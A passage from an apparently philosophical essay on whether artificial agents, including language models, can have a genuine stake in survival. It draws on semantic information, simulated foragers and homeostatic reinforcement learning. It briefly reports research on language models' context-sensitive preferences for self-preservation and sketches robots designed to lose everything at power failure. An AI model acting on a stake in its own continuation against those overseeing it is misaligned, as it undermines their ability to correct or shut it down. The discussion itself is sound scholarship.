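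To test for stakes, an experimenter could give a model the task it chose in half of its conversations and the task it rejected in the other half, then check whether it fared worse with the rejected task. It is hard to decide what to measure, because poorer work would matter to the user but not necessarily to the model. Wang and colleagues mention that Zhou and Ackerman tried to improve models' work by appealing to their preferences and found no reliable effect. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* describes experiments meant to study welfare directly, but it reports uncertainty about whether they measured it.

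Berg would look for the stake inside a single conversation. Language models can adapt to new information without any change to their weights, and some researchers think they do this through a process like the one used in training. If so, Berg argues, a model could have experiences while people use it. But even if models do adapt this way, his argument relies on the step from a signed error to a feeling, which was also doubtful in the corridor example.

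A preference for continuing to run would come closer to a stake in viability, but Trhlik and colleagues report that choices about self-preservation were among those most sensitive to context. Even if a model chose to keep running in every context, that would be only a preference unless its choices affected whether it kept running.

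## Artificial agents that can fail to survive

The corridor agent had no stake in reaching the lamp because nothing happened to it if it stayed in the dark. A designer could try to change that by giving an agent something to lose, such as fuel that runs out. To tell whether this works, we need to measure how much an agent's survival depends on what it detects.

### Information that affects survival

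Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, provide such a measure. They start from the usual measure of information, which counts correlations whether or not they are any use. One bit is enough to settle a choice between two equally likely possibilities. The number of bits that a system and its surroundings share is

*I* = Σ *p*(*x*, *y*) log₂ [*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*)*p*(*y*))],

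where *p*(*x*, *y*) is the probability that the system is in state *x* while its surroundings are in state *y*. If the two are independent, *I* is zero. A rock's temperature shares plenty of bits with the weather, but they don't help the rock to last.

Semantic information is the part of a system's information about its surroundings that makes a difference to its viability. Kolchinsky and Wolpert find it by scrambling. They calculate how well the system keeps itself in existence over some period, then repeat the calculation with *p*(*x*)*p*(*y*) in place of *p*(*x*, *y*), which breaks the link between system and surroundings. The information is worth the difference,

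Δ*V* = *V*(actual) − *V*(scrambled).

If we swap rocks between fields, they crumble no faster over the next year, so Δ*V* is close to zero. It is also close to zero if we move a hurricane to another stretch of warm ocean under cool air and check it an hour later. But birds that have hidden food for the winter would be more likely to die within the year if we moved them to random places, because they could no longer find their food.

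Partial scrambling shows how much of the information matters. Suppose food is in one of two places, and an agent has one bit of information about where it is and 1,000 bits about things that don't affect its survival. We could scramble the 1,000 bits without shortening the agent's life. The amount of semantic information is the smallest *I* that partial scrambling can leave without changing viability, which is one bit in this example.

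In one of Kolchinsky and Wolpert's examples, an agent stands in the middle of a row of five places and knows which one holds food. This knowledge amounts to log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. The agent can eat anything up to one place away, so it needs to know only whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or within reach. These possibilities have probabilities of 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, so knowing which is true takes about 1.37 bits. The other 0.95 bits could be wrong without harming the agent.

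Information can also make a system worse off. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a mutant bacterium that detects food and swims away from it. Scrambling the information would help this mutant, so Δ*V* is negative, but the amount of semantic information is still above zero because the information affects how the mutant fares. The same would be true of the turtle hatchlings that crawl inland towards street lights. If we judged stakes by the amount of semantic information, we could say, without appealing to its ancestors, that a hatchling has a stake in the light on both beaches.

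But the measure can't replace the tests for detection and preference, because it doesn't require a system to have separate sensors and motors, which distinguished bacteria from droplets.

### Choosing a measure of viability

Kolchinsky and Wolpert measure viability by negative entropy. Entropy measures how widely probability is spread over a system's possible states. Only a tiny fraction of the ways to arrange a bacterium's atoms would make a living bacterium, so a group of bacteria can stay alive only if its entropy stays low. But low entropy doesn't guarantee survival. They point out that a rhinoceros and a human both have low entropy, so a system's entropy doesn't show whether it has remained the same kind of thing.

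Negative entropy is a worse guide to survival in a simulation than in living things, because a dead bacterium becomes disordered on its own, while a dead simulated agent does so only if the program makes it. Suppose a simulated agent dies when its fuel counter reaches zero. Once a whole group of these agents has died, their counters all read zero, so the counters' entropy is as low as it can be and the agents score perfectly on the measure. In the example with five places, the program makes death a disordered state that the agent almost never leaves.

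Kolchinsky and Wolpert admit that viability is "exogenously determined by the scientist", which seems to conflict with their criticism of theories that start from a goal an outsider assigns to the system. They reply that viability applies to any physical system, and that an agent nearly always has to keep existing to achieve any other goal. But the exceptions are important here. An octopus guarding her eggs would probably live longer if we scrambled whatever keeps her beside them, so judged by viability, her information about the eggs harms her.

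### Foragers with failing sensors

Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*, measure viability by expected lifetime, which is easier to apply. Their simulated forager moves at a constant speed across a large square, burns fuel at a fixed rate and dies when its tank is empty. Units of food appear at random places and decay over time. The forager can detect food within a distance *R* and collect it within a shorter distance *r*. When it detects food, it turns and travels straight towards it until it eats.

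To degrade the sensor, they added a random error to the direction in which the forager set off. At a noise level of *η*, the error can be up to 180*η* degrees to either side, so the sensor is perfect when *η* is 0 and useless when *η* is 1. Each time the forager detects food, it gains about log₂(1/*η*) bits of information about the food's location. This is one bit when the error can be up to 90 degrees and two bits when it can be up to 45 degrees.

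Sowinski and colleagues simulated 10,000 foragers at each of 200 noise levels, all starting with their reserves half full. A little noise hardly shortened the foragers' lives, but above a certain level, expected lifetime fell sharply.

Geometry explains where this threshold lies. A forager that sets off at an angle *θ* to food at distance *R* will pass within *R* sin *θ* of it, and will miss the food if that is more than *r*. The threshold is therefore

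*η*c = (1/π) arcsin(*r*/*R*).

If the forager can detect food twice as far away as it can collect it, its heading can be off by up to 30 degrees and it will still collect the food. The threshold is 30/180, or 1/6, which corresponds to log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits. The forager needs to sense which sixth of the circle the food is in. A more accurate sensor only saves it from slight detours.

The threshold doesn't depend on the forager's speed or how fast it burns fuel. It was also the same for foragers that searched in other ways, such as wandering at random until they detected something.

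How much is at stake does depend on the food supply. With a useless sensor, a forager's expected lifetime is

(*s*₀/*μ*) / (1 − *v*/*v**),

where *s*₀ is its starting fuel, *μ* is the rate at which it burns fuel and *v* is its speed. At the speed *v**, the food it runs into by chance replaces fuel as fast as it burns it. At half that speed, it lives twice as long as its starting fuel would last. As its speed approaches *v**, it becomes practically immortal even with a useless sensor, so scrambling no longer makes much difference. Scrambling also makes little difference at very low speeds, because the forager finds so little food that it soon dies anyway. So the same forager can pass the test for stakes in one environment and fail it in another, like a bacterium in a well-stirred flask.

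Between those extremes, the forager passes all three tests if we treat nearness to food as the gradient. A false reading sends it the wrong way, and it heads for food again after we move it. Scrambling its sensor shortens its life.

Sowinski and colleagues say that viability is defined "endogenously", from within the system. Kolchinsky, a co-author, had earlier written with Wolpert that the scientist chooses it. Both views are partly right, because how long a forager lasts depends only on the forager and its food, but the researchers decided that lasting longer counts as doing better.

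### Reward as the reduction of a need

The forager follows fixed rules, so it doesn't learn to look for food. In homeostatic reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards that depend on the state of its own body. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, developed the theory to explain how animals learn to meet their needs. Each quantity that the body regulates, such as glucose or temperature, has a set point. The agent's need, or drive, is its distance from those set points,

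*D* = (Σ |*h*ᵢ* − *h*ᵢ|ⁿ)^(1/*m*),

where *h*ᵢ is the current level of a quantity, *h*ᵢ* is its set point, and *n* and *m* determine how steeply the need grows. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces *D*.

Suppose an agent regulates only its energy, with a set point of 10, and *n* and *m* are both 1. At level 6 its need is 4. Eating food worth 3 units brings it to level 9, where its need is 1, so it receives a reward of +3. If it eats the same food at level 9, it overshoots to level 12, its need rises from 1 to 2, and it receives −1. At level 8.5 it would receive no reward, because the food would move it from 1.5 below the set point to 1.5 above.

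In this version, the reward for food is +3 at both level 4 and level 6. Animals work harder for food when they are hungrier, so Keramati and Gutkin make *n* larger than *m*. With *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, the need is the square of the distance, so the reward becomes 36 − 9 = 27 at level 4 and 16 − 1 = 15 at level 6.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that maximising this reward over time is the same as staying as close as possible to the set point, provided later rewards count for less. Suppose an agent at level 6 can either eat 4 units now or let itself fall to level 2 and then eat 8. If we use simple distance again, the first plan earns +4 and the second earns −4 and then +8, so both total +4. If a reward one step later is worth 10 per cent less, the second plan earns only −4 + 7.2 = 3.2. Without this discount, an agent would have no reason to avoid nearly starving, as long as it could eat enough afterwards.

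The theory also explains why animals sometimes act before a need arises. Alcohol lowers an animal's body temperature, but when a signal came before each daily injection, the drop largely disappeared over eight days. When the signal came without an injection, the animals' temperature rose above normal. A simulated agent learned the same early response, because warming up in advance kept it closer to its set point over the day.

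Animals can't wait until they have digested a meal to learn what it was worth. Keramati and Gutkin propose that they estimate its value from taste and smell, which would explain why thirsty animals learned to peck a key that gave them water by mouth, but not one that sent water directly to the stomach. The estimate can be wrong. If a sweetener tastes like 3 units of food but contains none, an agent at level 6 earns a reward of +3 and stays at level 6. It could keep earning rewards this way while it starved. This agent therefore has a standard by which its reward can be misleading, which the corridor agent lacked.

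Later work has extended the theory. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies it to the brain's response to salt, and *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* uses it to model how artificial agents eat over long periods.

### The set point is also a number

It doesn't matter that a designer picked the simulated agent's set point of 10, just as it didn't matter that a designer picked the reward in the corridor. But changing the agent's set point to 20 would only make it eat until it reached 20, leaving it no worse off, whereas raising a person's temperature set point by ten degrees would kill them.

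A need doesn't create a stake unless something else depends on meeting it. In one simulation, Keramati and Gutkin started 100,000 agents 30 units from the set point and let each take 1,500 steps up or down. None ended up more than 61 units away. They take this to show how animals could learn to avoid fatal extremes without experiencing them. But the agents could move up or down freely, and the simulation had no level that would kill them.

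A designer could make the program end the agent's run whenever its level left the range from 2 to 18. A set point of 20 would then be fatal, and scrambling the agent's reading of its own level would usually shorten its run. This would put the agent in the same position as the forager, and the critic can say that neither of them really dies.

### Whether a simulated death destroys anything

Sowinski and colleagues ran two million simulated foragers in their main experiment. A forager died when a counter reached zero, which did not harm the computer, and anyone with the program could run the same forager again.

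A functionalist, who thinks that what a thing does matters more than what it is made of, can answer that a bacterium's death doesn't destroy any atoms either. Death ends the way the atoms are organised, and a simulated agent's organisation can end too. Being able to restart the agent from a saved copy doesn't change this, just as being able to rebuild dead bacteria atom by atom wouldn't stop poison from killing them.

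This is a good answer in general, but it doesn't help the forager much, because the forager has a problem unrelated to being simulated. It consists of a fuel level, a position, a heading and a record of whether it has a target. It doesn't use its fuel to repair anything, and it would carry on indefinitely if we deleted the line of code that stops it when its fuel reaches zero. Egbert's simulated bacterium would fall apart without food even if the program had no rule saying when it was dead.

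The other problem is what to count as the system, because Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure depends on where we draw the line between a system and its surroundings. Scrambling the forager's sensor shortens the forager's existence but has no effect on how long the computer exists. They suggest choosing the boundary that gives the most semantic information, which would favour the forager. But this won't persuade someone who denies that the forager exists in the relevant sense, because the calculation already counts the end of its run as a loss.

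### The argument for mortal hardware

Kiefer (2025) argues in *On the possibility of deep alignment* that an agent running on an ordinary computer can't value anything, however we write its objective. He thinks genuine valuing requires "mortal computation", in which the software lives or dies with the hardware, and not just a machine that can break.

Kiefer's argument begins with the claim that an agent's desires have to start its actions from within. He argues that desires can do this in living things because thinking and physical activity are the same process. Small random fluctuations in cells combine to influence what the whole animal does, so its uncertainty about what to do is also a physical fact about its body. A digital computer has to suppress such fluctuations so that each transistor registers a clear 0 or 1. Fluctuations large enough to get through would crash the program. The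 hardware's own activity therefore contributes nothing to what a simulated agent wants.

Kiefer compares the computer to a sign with letters made of fire. The fire is active, but the message depends only on the shape of the letters, so anything else that glows would work just as well. He contrasts this with an ordinary fire, which grows by itself once lit.

Kiefer concludes that homeostatic objectives don't solve the problem. They might lead an agent to avoid its destruction, and they are less worrying than a drive to accumulate something without limit. But the program still determines how the agent interprets its objective, as a "transcendent law of its universe". Living things can change what governs them. People alter their set points by changing their habits, and sometimes modify deep-seated fears. A simulated agent might be clever enough to rewrite its control system, but Kiefer thinks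 it would have no motive to, because its objective doesn't specify how the program should interpret it.

Kiefer anticipates the functionalist reply that we can add random fluctuations to a simulation. A program's random numbers usually come from a fixed calculation, and he regards hardware that produces real randomness as only a first step, because fluctuations pervade the whole body of a living thing. Yet he says it makes little difference to his argument whether the causes of these fluctuations are truly random or just too complex to know. If so, it is hard to see why an agent would need physical noise rather than a calculation it can't predict.

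Kiefer makes a more damaging concession in a footnote, where he allows that our own universe might be a simulation and says that his distinction between living beings and simulations would still hold inside it. In that case, a being can value things even though a program ultimately produces everything it does. A functionalist can then raise the case of a simulated creature whose thinking depends on its simulated chemistry as ours depends on real chemistry. It would relate to its world as we relate to ours, so Kiefer would need another reason to deny that it values anything.

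Even if Kiefer is right about motivation, a digital agent could still have a stake. The thermostat with fragile circuits has no motives in his sense, but a false reading can destroy it. Kiefer also counts fire as a minimal form of life, whereas under the three-part definition a fire doesn't sense anything because it has no detector.

### A simulated person who regulates the wrong temperature

Demski's *Questioning Computationalism* describes a related argument by a researcher named Sahil. In it, you are lying in bed, adjusting the blankets and opening the window to stay comfortable. An alien intelligence secretly scans you and your surroundings and runs a perfect simulation of them. The simulated person goes on adjusting simulated blankets. The alien computer also has to stay within a safe temperature range. If it overheats, the simulated person will cease to exist, but nothing that person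 does with the simulated window will cool the computer.

Sahil concludes that simulation cuts the connection between thoughts about temperature and the temperature that matters. A program can run on many kinds of hardware, which is usually an advantage, but this also means that it needn't register anything about that hardware. Sahil expects this to make language models poor at defending themselves, though Demski is not convinced.

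Demski replies, "you can just tell sim-me!" Once the simulated person knows about the computer, they can try to keep it cool. Sahil accepts that this is possible but thinks it would be harder than Demski expects. He adds that the simulation would no longer be perfect, since the original person in bed hasn't been told anything. That is a fair point against people who claim that a perfect copy would lack nothing, but it doesn't affect the claim that a simulated agent could have a stake, because such an agent needn't be a perfect copy of anyone.

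The tests help to separate two temperatures in this case. The simulated person detects the temperature of the simulated bedroom and prefers it to be comfortable. The computer's temperature affects whether they survive, but they can't sense it because they don't detect it. Similarly, someone asleep in a room filling with carbon monoxide may die of a gas they can't detect, while still feeling the cold and pulling up a blanket. The example therefore shows that the simulated person lacks a detector for the computer's temperature, but leaves open whether they have a stake in the temperature of the simulated bedroom.

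We could supply the missing connection without telling the person anything. Suppose the simulated bedroom warms up whenever the computer does, and opening the simulated window turns on a real fan. When the computer gets hot, the person feels hot and opens the window, which cools the computer. If we replaced the temperature reading with a recording from a cool day, the person would leave the window shut, and the computer might fail. The person would now have a stake in the computer's temperature, although they would think they were only cooling the room.

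Sahil objects that adding a sensor can give an agent information but can't make the agent care about it. He points to people who can detect pain but have no urge to avoid it, many of whom die young. Demski answers that reinforcement-learning agents have a separate channel for reward, which shapes what they pursue. Sahil replies that it's unclear what kind of caring this is. We don't have to settle that to apply the three-part definition, because an agent that reliably avoids damage passes the test for preference whether or not it cares. An agent that detects damage and does nothing about it fails the test.

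Demski also reports that Dennett, late in his life, suggested that neurons have to work for their energy, whereas a computer powers every transistor however useful it is, and that this difference might be essential to intelligence. Demski's first response was that software can simulate competition, as programs that imitate evolution have done for decades. He also doubts that idle neurons die. Even if Dennett was right, a neuron's stake in its own energy supply wouldn't by itself give the whole brain a stake, and an animal can have a stake in finding food even if all its neurons get the same supply of energy.

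### What an artificial agent would need

If viability is the standard, an artificial agent could meet it fairly easily. Suppose we put the corridor agent in a small solar-powered robot and store its weights in memory that is erased when the power fails. We also reward it for keeping its battery near a set point, so that it seeks light when the battery is low. If we replaced its light readings with a recording, it would be more likely to stay in the shade, run out of power and lose everything it had learned. The robot would therefore have a stake in where it goes, even though the designer wrote the reward.

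The blank memory is important because, if the robot kept its weights when the battery went flat, recharging it would make it as good as before. Tying the reward to the battery also makes the stake less accidental than the fragile thermostat's, as long as the set point is high enough to keep the memory working.

On the selection account, fragility is neither necessary nor sufficient for having a stake. A robot that someone designed from scratch would have no stake in the light, even if darkness destroyed it. The foragers of Sowinski and colleagues have no stake either, because the researchers wrote their rules by hand. To give foragers a stake, we could start with many that follow random rules, copy the longest-lived ones with small changes, and repeat for many generations. The resulting foragers would have their sensors because those sensors had helped earlier foragers find food. This could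 happen in a simulation, unless the account requires real reproduction.

The self-maintenance account is much stricter, because it requires an agent to keep rebuilding parts that would otherwise break down, and its steering must help it do so. The solar robot doesn't qualify, since it doesn't use the energy it gets from light to make or repair its own panels, wheels or circuits. The most promising candidates may be chemical. *Chemical Systems for Wetware Artificial Life*, a review of research on synthetic cells, notes that Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measure can apply to cells that aren't alive but stay out of equilibrium. A simulation like Egbert's has the right organisation, so it would qualify unless the agent also has to exchange real matter with its surroundings, as Jonas's argument suggests.

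On Kiefer's account, the solar robot doesn't qualify while it runs on an ordinary digital chip, even if the chip is made easier to destroy. It would need hardware in which physical fluctuations are part of the thinking. Kiefer believes thermodynamic computers, which use noise in their components to represent uncertainty, already achieve this on a small scale. He also mentions machines built from living cells. He advises great caution about making complex versions of either, because he regards them as new forms of life.
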